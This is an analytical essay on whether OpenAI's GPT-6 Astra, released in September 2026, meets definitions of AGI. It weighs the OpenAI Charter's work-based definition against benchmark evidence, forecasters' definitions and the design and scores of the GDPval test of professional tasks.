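# What Evidence Would Show That AI Has Reached AGI: Tests of Paid Work or a Set of Specialised Benchmarks

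## What was claimed in September 2026?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The same day, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his view artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means AI with general ability at roughly the human level or above. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition, so assessing a claim that AGI is here requires knowing both what the speaker means by the term and what evidence could confirm the claim.

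### The briefing

Brockman ended a closed press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported for the technology site VentureBeat in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. That line made the headlines, but his earlier remarks were more guarded and have to be pieced together from several outlets. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, in which Asianet Newsable relays The Verge's account, has the fullest wording of two key remarks. In one, Brockman gave his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there". In the other, he imagined people a couple of years from now asking when AGI came into being. He guessed they would answer "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model".

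*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it came in bits and pieces. If people want to call Astra the first AGI, he told the room, "I think it's reasonable".

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had contained such a trigger) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, from the Swiss newspaper Blick, reports that he also said AGI has no sharp threshold that anyone could measure mathematically. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing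 the Washington Post, reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualifies.

So the company's president holds a personal opinion, and the company has taken no formal position. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world but does not claim that it is AGI. The closest it comes is a remark in the mathematics and science section by Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI about the "end of one era, start of another". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* both distinguished the president's view from the company's, but Franzen wrote that the company itself says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

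Brockman's main reason was computer use, the model's ability to operate a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. He argued that, until now, people have had to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI system to use. A model that can read the screen needs far fewer connectors, because the programs already have an interface built for people. According to Blick, he also said that the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office chores.

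Siegler took the whole episode as marketing. It may have been that too, but the argument about generality is serious, and readers can assess it regardless of who profits from it. Its weak point is that it mostly concerns which tasks a model can attempt, rather than how well it does them. A model that can open any spreadsheet may still fill it in worse than an accountant would. We cannot tell how often that happens from the video OpenAI showed reporters, which Forlini found seamless "albeit staged".

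### The definition and the missing test

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of the company's mission from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this into two requirements, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do the work without a person directing every step. Under this definition, matching people is not enough because the system has to "outperform" them, but it could still be very bad at a large minority of jobs because it only has to do so at "most" work.

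Retellings often lose the Charter's wording. Forlini gives the definition as performing *all* economically valuable work as well as people or better. That is harder to meet because it covers all such work rather than most, and easier because matching people is enough. The Next Web cites another OpenAI definition, that AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. An imaginary system that autonomously beats people at 60% of paid work and fails at the rest would meet the Charter definition but not Forlini's version, and it is hard to say whether it would meet the "smarter" one.

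OpenAI also has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that GDPval was "notably absent" from the launch material, so the company's case rested more on a "mosaic of specialized benchmarks" than on its main test of occupational performance.

The tables on OpenAI's launch page bear this out. They hold forty rows of results under nine headings, from computer use to cybersecurity, and none is for GDPval. OpenAI did publish some results about work. One row is for AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multistep workflow, and another is for Agents' Last Exam, which Business Standard describes as a benchmark of realistic office tasks. But every column is for an AI model, from OpenAI or a competitor, so the tables give no figures for people. Because the definition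 of AGI includes the words "outperform humans", that seems a larger gap than the absence of any one test.

The omission alone reveals little. Astra may have scored poorly on GDPval, or its developer may have decided that the test had outlived its use or failed to run it in time. The launch page gives no reason, so treating the omission as a hidden failure is a guess. TechRepublic itself grants that the omission does not invalidate Astra's other results.

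### Four terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, a model carries out tasks on a computer and receives a percentage score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. That score means little unless it is compared with others on the same tasks.

When those other scores come from people, they are a *human baseline*. A baseline depends on which people took the test and what the testers counted. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, gives players small, unfamiliar games without instructions. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48%, while Business Standard reports that human testers solve essentially all of the games. Both may be right if the 48% reflects how few moves people needed and Business Standard's claim reflects only whether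 they finished. Readers who see only one of these reports will judge a high score on the benchmark very differently from those who see only the other.

A *harness* is the software around the model during a test, which sets the tools it can use, what it remembers and what it sees at each step. In August the chipmaker Nvidia reported 100% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3 games, using its own harness with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic puts the model's score without that harness at roughly 30%. The comparison is rough, since the 100% covers only the public games, but the harness probably accounts for much of the difference. Business Standard reports a similar gap for Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another. Each score reflects a model in a particular setup, so a claim about AGI has to make clear whether it is about the model itself or the model with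 its harness.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. OpenAI applies the word to three tests on its launch page. One is ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the models' exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, which leaves room for a better model to score higher.

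### Three claims in one briefing

Brockman's remarks run together three claims:

- Astra meets a stated definition of AGI.
- Historians will date AGI to about now.
- An era has begun.

They sound alike, and one could easily accept or reject them as a package, but quite different evidence bears on each.

Researchers can test today whether Astra meets a definition of AGI, provided that someone fixes the definition first. For the Charter definition, they would compare Astra, working largely unsupervised, with people on a fair sample of paid work. If people still do better at most kinds of work, the claim that Astra meets that definition is false. In the reported remarks, Brockman does not tie "We're there" to a definition, so it can't be tested in this way, although it sounds like a claim of this kind. Nor could any test show whether a system has met a "spiritual concept".

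The remark about looking back is a forecast of other people's judgement, so no test of Astra can settle it. If later models make Astra look like one step among many, historians may pick another date or decline to pick one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a firm that benchmarks models, already lists a newer release, GPT-6.2 Astra, and suggests using that instead. People often date a change from its first clear sign, so the forecast could come true even if Astra falls short of the Charter definition. It could also turn out wrong if Astra meets the definition but an earlier model had already met it. Present test scores are only loosely relevant, because using them to judge the forecast means extrapolating a trend.

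The claim that an era has begun is about the world around the model. Evidence for it would be changes in who does which work and in what firms will pay for AI systems to do, and those changes take time to appear. At the launch, they had made little progress in the area Brockman stressed. Forlini noted that, for most people, an AI that operates the computer was still not a mainstream part of work.

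On a weaker reading, Brockman claimed only that it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the era has started. Blick's reporter called this a convenient shift, since nobody can refute a feeling. That criticism is fair, but if no finding could count against the claim, Brockman's supporters can't use Astra's results as evidence for it either.

### Which tests could support it?

The claim can be tested if it means that Astra meets a definition of AGI, but people who read it that way still disagree about the tests.

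Some people think only performance at paid work can show that AI has reached AGI. This follows almost directly from the Charter, which defines AGI in terms of work, so a test of mathematics or of unfamiliar games is at best indirect evidence. The model would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, as Blick points out, and that is a high bar. People who hold this view may doubt GDPval itself, but they think the case for AGI must rest on some test of that kind, and that strong results on other tests cannot replace it.

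Others start from the word "general". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* describes AGI as a system that carries its reasoning and knowledge across many domains, so that nobody has to build a separate system for each. Paid jobs are an uneven sample of those domains. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that because of the G in AGI there will probably "never be a single test" for it. If he is right, a set of varied tests is the right kind of evidence, and the question is whether OpenAI's forty rows cover enough domains. Walsh doubts that Astra would pass a broad enough set, and expects that one could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

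It may also be that neither kind of test is enough. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Her premise seems to support a more neutral conclusion, since without a standard nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

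It is also possible to accept the Charter definition and doubt only the tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize, whose benchmark gave Astra one of its best results, does not consider saturating that benchmark proof of AGI, because its puzzles are closed and deterministic while the real world is open-ended. Tests of paid work also have to restrict and simplify the jobs they copy, though less severely. If that removes what makes the jobs hard, better tests of either kind will not be enough, and the evidence will have to come from work that AI systems do for people who pay for it.

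## Should AGI be defined by performance at paid work?

People who want to judge AGI by paid work rely on the Charter's one-sentence definition. OpenAI didn't specify a test, a percentile of human workers or a rule for adding up different kinds of work. That was reasonable for a document that set out a mission and some promises, as the Charter did when it was new in April 2018 and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it. In one promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would start helping it. The typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which a rough idea of AGI is enough to judge. Checking a claim that AGI is already here takes more precision, because the answer can depend on the details OpenAI left out.

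### The definition, clause by clause

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that only helps a person do a job, but it leaves open how much help the system itself may get. On a strict reading, a person states the goal and the system does everything else, including noticing its own mistakes. On a looser reading, a person may check the result and send it back for changes, which is how many employees work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that OpenAI named autonomy without giving a condition that anyone could verify. The paper contrasts this with Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades autonomy on a separate scale from performance and generality.

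The Charter's plural "systems" covers both a single model that could do most jobs and a thousand programs, each built for one occupation, that might together outperform people at most work. The single model would be general in the ordinary sense of the word, but none of the thousand programs would have to be.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, price or some mixture of them. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before the large companies did, has been using Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Astra therefore outperforms him only if speed counts. The Charter also gives no way to weigh a system's errors against its successes. A system might do better than an accountant on nine tax returns and make a ruinous mistake on the tenth.

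Outperforming people at paid work is a higher bar than doing acceptable work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers complete over 60,000 evaluations of AI models' work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the researchers expect 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". A system could reach 97% by that standard and still do the work worse than almost everyone paid to do it.

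"Humans" is the vaguest word in the sentence. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that companies' definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over all humanity, or even many people working together. The choice matters a great deal for skilled work. Most people can't translate a Japanese contract at all, so beating the average person at it shows very little. Beating a typical professional translator would show more, and beating the best one would show much more. Since the Charter is about work, the natural comparison seems to be with people who do the job in question, though their skill still varies widely.

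"Most" presumably means more than half, but half of what? One could count tasks, hours, wages or occupations.

Finally, the phrase "economically valuable work" makes no exception for physical work. Read plainly, it includes the work of cooks, nurses and bricklayers, so a system without a body would have to make up for all those jobs with other kinds of work. Google DeepMind's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, avoids this problem by covering only "most cognitive tasks". People who discuss the Charter definition sometimes restrict it in the same way without saying so, which makes it much easier to meet.

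### An example with invented numbers

Suppose desk work takes up 40% of all paid hours in a country and earns 60% of all wages. An AI system outperforms typical workers on 90% of that desk work, and on nothing else. The system then covers 36% of all hours (90% of 40%) and 54% of all wages (90% of 60%). It therefore meets a threshold of "most" work if work is measured by wages, but falls well short if work is measured by hours.

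The 54% rests on a further assumption, that the desk work the system can do pays as well per hour as the desk work it can't. The figure may therefore be too high. If the tenth of desk work that the system can't do consists of negotiating and taking final decisions, and pays twice as much per hour as the rest, it accounts for about 18% of desk wages. The system then covers only 49% of all wages and fails on this count too.

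Occupations are harder to count. If the missing tenth is spread evenly across desk jobs, the system can do 90% of each job but none of them completely. The count is then zero if the system must outperform people at all of an occupation, but it includes every desk occupation if 90% is enough. Whether desk occupations make up most occupations depends partly on how finely statisticians have divided office jobs compared with manual ones. Counting tasks has the same difficulty, because "handle the correspondence" might be one task or twenty.

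| What "most" refers to (invented economy) | Share covered | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of all paid work | 36% | No |
| Wages, if all desk work pays equally | 54% | Yes |
| Wages, if the missing tenth pays double | 49% | No |
| Occupations, if the system must do every task | 0% | No |
| Hours of desk work only | 90% | Yes |

The system is the same in every row. Two people could agree on all of its test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

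The words "economically valuable" suggest choosing the row weighted by wages, since a wage is at least a rough price for the work. According to Fletcher and Khan, Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and gets hired without anyone learning that it is an AI. He would call AI transformative once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. But a system can then qualify by doing the work of a well-paid minority. In the invented economy, AGI would have arrived while people were still better than any machine at the work that fills 64% of working hours.

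Evaluators can measure how much work a system could take over by the hours people spend on that work or by the wages employers pay for it. Either measure seems defensible, but evaluators should choose one before they see the results.

### The case for the definition

Despite its gaps, the Charter definition includes a human baseline, which many AI benchmarks lack. Showing that a system meets the definition requires finding out how well people do the same work.

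A work-based definition also concerns something that people outside the field have reason to care about. Aguilera Briones considers this the best defence of such definitions, because whatever AGI is, its arrival matters for its effect on work. A machine that could do most jobs would change incomes, careers and the balance of power between employers and workers, whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. Most people's lives would change little if a machine could solve every puzzle but could not hold down a job.

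Another advantage of using paid work is that nobody designed it as a test for AI. Occupations vary widely, so a trick that helps an AI with surveying probably won't help it with paralegal work, dispatching or midwifery. But developers can still choose which occupations to test, so this advantage depends on which ones they include.

Another argument is that judging OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own definition is fair, because critics who do so aren't changing the standard. I put less weight on this, partly because the company has also used the "smarter than humans" definition, which appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* as part of almost the same mission statement. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that they are less about a future AGI and more about the present. OpenAI's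 *Our principles* promises openness about changes to the company's operating principles, so OpenAI could publicly drop the old definition. Even if the Charter binds OpenAI, that doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt its definition.

### Objections and replies

One objection to a work-based definition is that it confuses what a system can do with what it costs, what the law permits and what firms decide to buy. An employer may replace a clerk with a program that is worse than the clerk but a hundred times cheaper. A program that drafts legal arguments better than most lawyers may be barred from representing anyone. Neither outcome is a measure of the system's ability. Aguilera Briones adds that a system can match people in areas where there is no job market. In an extreme case, Fletcher and Khan report from leaked documents that Microsoft and OpenAI once tied AGI to a threshold of $100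 billion in profits, which a company could reach with a mediocre model and a very good advertising business.

This complaint is weaker than it looks when applied to the Charter itself, because "outperform" doesn't mean "replace". Researchers can compare a system's work with a person's without asking whether anyone would hire the system. Some forecasters make this distinction explicit. A common threshold in their work, as Aguilera Briones describes it, is that AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not firms have adopted it. He also notes that feasibility is hard to establish until someone tries. A trial can show that a system writes a good project plan, but people mostly have to let it run the project to find out whether it can do so for a year with clients who change their minds.

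Another objection is that the definition leaves out unpaid activities, such as raising children, looking after a sick parent and keeping a neighbourhood association going. These all take intelligence, much of it social and some of it physical, so a definition of *general* intelligence that ignores them looks oddly narrow. A defender can reply that much unpaid activity has a paid counterpart. Nurseries, care homes and restaurants employ people to do what families do for free, so a fair sample of paid work already includes many of the same tasks.

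That reply works only if the sample includes physical and personal work, so someone who restricts the definition to desk work can't use it. That restriction makes AGI easiest to reach, but it also makes the definition least general, so meeting it supports a weaker claim.

Whether a system meets this definition can also change as its use spreads. When AI takes over a kind of work, the price of that work tends to fall, and so does its share of what is economically valuable. In the version of the invented economy where the system covers 54% of wages, its spread might halve the pay for everything it can do and change nothing else. That work would then earn 27 units instead of 54, while the rest would still earn 46. The system's share would drop to 27 out of 73, or 37%, so it would no longer count as AGI.

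Fixing a date in the definition solves most of this problem. Forecasters who specify "2025 roles" or "2025 performance" have done so, and OpenAI could too. After ten years, a fixed list of jobs will include work that nobody does any more and omit work that has since appeared, but this is a minor problem for a claim made in September 2026.

The deepest objection comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In a 2019 paper, he argued that skill at a task isn't intelligence, because even a system with little ability to generalise can reach a high score if its developer gives it enough examples of the task or tunes it enough. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, on tasks the system wasn't prepared for. If two systems fill in customs forms equally well, one after seeing ten forms and the other after ten million, the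 first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition. The Charter definition doesn't distinguish between them, because they are equally good at the work.

Chollet's benchmarks apply this idea with puzzles that people find easy and that a system can't solve by memorising examples. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the later ARC-AGI-3 are much higher, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to current systems. Chollet's objection would still hold if every system passed his puzzles, because it concerns what a high score on familiar tasks can prove.

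One answer is that for many purposes it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills. A shipping company that gets correct customs forms gains nothing from knowing how the system learned to fill them in. If developers used extensive training to give a system skill in every occupation, the effects on workers would be the same as if it had learned them all quickly. Another answer is that the same criticism applies to ARC-AGI. Aguilera Briones reports the worry that it measures a knack for one class of abstract puzzle, which is no more "general" than a list of jobs. Chollet's defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds that reply reasonable but still regards the strictness of the test as a choice.

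I think the objection is strongest where the work is unfamiliar. Jobs change, new employees learn by doing them, and a good part of many jobs is handling cases the manual doesn't cover. If a system has to be retrained for each new situation, its developer will have to keep paying to train it, and it won't outperform people at the whole job for long. So we can keep the Charter definition and still accept Chollet's point that a test of work should include tasks the developer could not have prepared for.

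Other researchers disagree about generality without referring to paid work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that how general a system is and how capable it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were clumsy but general. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. The Charter definition differs from both views because it requires both breadth and a high level of capability, regardless of how the system learned.

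This suggests that defining AGI by performance at paid work is a good way to decide whether AI can do most of the economy's work, but a poor way to decide whether a machine is intelligent. Someone who announces an "AGI era" is presumably making a claim about the world as well as about a machine's mind, so it seems fair to judge that claim by how well AI does paid work.

### How forecasters define it

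Researchers who survey experts about AGI have had to define it more exactly than OpenAI, since a forecast of an undefined event is useless. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It uses two definitions, both given in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

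In the latest round of the survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, which is defined in terms of tasks, a 50% chance by 2042 and the automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be about the same. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording play a part. In the 2023 round, some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, as the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

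Both dates have moved earlier. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the forecast for full automation was 2116 in 2023. The sample has weaknesses. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and about 10% responded. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists sensitivity to framing and the selection of respondents among the known biases of such surveys.

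The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction), fills in nearly every gap in the Charter's definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

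The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra's release. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for the agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. These are forecasts of when a panel will agree that the system exists, which could be later than when it first exists.

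| Definition | Compared with | How much work | Cost | Latest median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans" | "Most" | Not stated | None |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | At most 5 times human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens by 2100 |

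The forecast dates don't get later as the definitions get harder. High-level machine intelligence includes physical tasks, allows no exceptions and must undercut human wages, yet its median date is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a high price. The Institute's tougher human comparison may explain some of the difference, as may the fact that the two surveys asked different people at different times. None of these dates can safely be read as the date for AGI under the Charter. The definitions imply only that the Charter's milestone should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that could do *every* task better than workers could also do most of them better.

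A system can meet the Institute's definition of AGI without meeting the Charter's, even though the Charter's "most" sounds looser. The system in the invented economy outperforms people on 90% of desk work. If it does so in every desk occupation, against 90th-percentile professionals and at an acceptable price, it fully meets the Institute's definition. But that work makes up only 36% of all hours worked, so the system falls short of "most" when work is measured in hours.

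Definitions that leave out work can produce quite different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, and 22.3% of respondents said that it already exists. The percentage deserves little weight because it represents about 23 people in a news site's poll, but it does show that some researchers who publish on AI believe AI already meets a definition of this kind.

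### Who sets the definition, and who checks it

Aguilera Briones doesn't offer a definition of his own. His framework, DAF-AGI, is a procedure for judging whether a definition could serve as a public standard, one by which outsiders could settle a dispute about whether AGI has arrived. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it can become a test whose outcome competent people would agree on
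- whether it requires breadth, over areas fixed in advance or over unfamiliar conditions
- whether it makes clear what part autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the standard or group of people for comparison
- whether its meaning stays stable over time, so that old and new results remain comparable

He refuses to add the ratings up, because a total would hide the disagreements that he wants to expose.

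The Charter definition gets "partial" on all five criteria. It does better than the popular idea that a system is AGI if it beats people at many cognitive tasks, which he rates low on everything except the first criterion, but worse than Chollet's definition, which he rates high on testability, breadth and the standard of comparison. The ratings measure how useful a definition is for settling disputes, so a definition could describe intelligence perfectly and still score badly.

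An audit of the people behind the definition accompanies the ratings. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may change it. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and has money at stake either way, because declaring AGI may help it raise funds and delaying the declaration may spare it regulation. Nobody has the job of certifying the result, outsiders have no means of appeal, and OpenAI can revise the definition internally. Aguilera Briones notes that an interested author doesn't make a definition wrong, though it is a reason to want someone else to do the checking.

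He illustrates this with OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Public reports indicate that, under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so. In April 2026 they amended the contract again, so that the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones. The two parties with most reason to define AGI precisely first changed who decided whether it had been reached, and then removed much of the need for that decision.

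Aguilera Briones applies the framework to a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can be confirmed only under the popular performance definition. Under economic definitions, including the Charter's, it cannot be settled without evidence that AI has broadly substituted for human labour.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did all the scoring and ran the trial himself, and he says nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so he offers no verdict on Astra. He also paraphrases the Charter as requiring work "at or above human level" and scores it on that basis, although OpenAI wrote "outperform".

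Requiring evidence of substitution also seems too strict, at least under the Charter definition. If researchers took a fair sample of paid work, gave it to a largely unsupervised system and to people who do it for a living, and found the system better at most of it, that would be good evidence that the system met the definition, even if no firm had yet replaced anyone. Firms could also replace people broadly just because a system was cheaper, even if it wasn't better at the work. But Aguilera Briones is right that superior results on a selection of cognitive tasks aren't enough, because they don't show how the system would do at the rest of the work.

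## What does GDPval measure, and what do its scores show?

GDPval, which OpenAI launched on 25 September 2025, compares AI systems with people who do the same work for a living. This is the kind of comparison the Charter definition calls for, but GDPval covers only office work. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) links the test to the company's mission on AGI but doesn't present it as a test of AGI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* came closer, describing it as an early attempt to find out how near OpenAI's systems were to outperforming humans at economically valuable work.

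Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models directly in *GDPval* instead of waiting for economic statistics, because figures on adoption and growth lag behind what a technology can already do. Firms, for example, took years or decades to adopt electricity and computers.

### How OpenAI chose the work

GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers chose them from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together these sectors produce about 76% of GDP. In each sector, the researchers took the "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages, up to a maximum of five. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the tasks, which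 came from the US Department of Labor's O*NET database.

The occupations classed as digital include software developers, lawyers and financial managers, but also registered nurses, concierges and recreation workers, who are included for the part of their job that can be done on a computer. One of the work products that OpenAI mentions is a nursing care plan, which a model can write without providing any physical care. A high score for nursing therefore shows only that a model does the paperwork well.

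Professionals from these occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, at employers such as Goldman Sachs, BBC News and Massachusetts General Hospital. Fewer than one in ten applicants were selected. OpenAI's models screened each draft for obvious faults, then at least three human reviewers (five on average) checked it and asked for changes. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from this open subset.

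### One task, from request to grade

Every task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the work to hand in. One of the examples that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, gave at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 was a discounted cash flow model, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). This is a spreadsheet that a financial analyst uses to estimate a company's value from the cash it is likely to bring in.

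In an invented version of that task, a manager writes that a client may buy a regional parcel company and wants to know what it is worth. The manager attaches three years of accounts and a page of assumptions about growth and interest rates, and asks for a spreadsheet with working formulas, a table showing how the value changes with the growth rate, and a one-page summary for the client. The expert who wrote the task spends five hours on it, the median for the open subset. OpenAI prices the task by multiplying those hours by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The model gets the same request and files and returns a spreadsheet and a summary. It can't ask the manager what the client cares about, and the manager never sends the work back for changes.

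Half of the real tasks in the full set take an expert four hours or less, but the longest took an estimated 605 hours. An industrial engineer who worked on the project singled out redesign tasks with precisely measured drawings, which required thinking about visibility and how far workers would have to walk.

Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and its accompanying files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

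Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other sees a winner. Under this scoring, two graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would agree about 56% of the time, so 71% is well short of consensus.

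Random disagreement between graders largely averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but a bias they all share does not. The automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders and don't consider the automated one a full substitute.

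### The scores from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human expert's or better, a figure known as the *win-or-tie rate*. These early scores depended partly on presentation. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and layout faults, its win-or-tie rate rose by 5 percentage points, and it stopped producing the black squares that had marred more than half of its PDFs.

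The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported OpenAI's next big gain in December 2025. The most recent win-or-tie rates appear to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Published | Model | Score on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| September 2025 | o4-mini | 29.1% |
| September 2025 | o3 | 35.2% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% |
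| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

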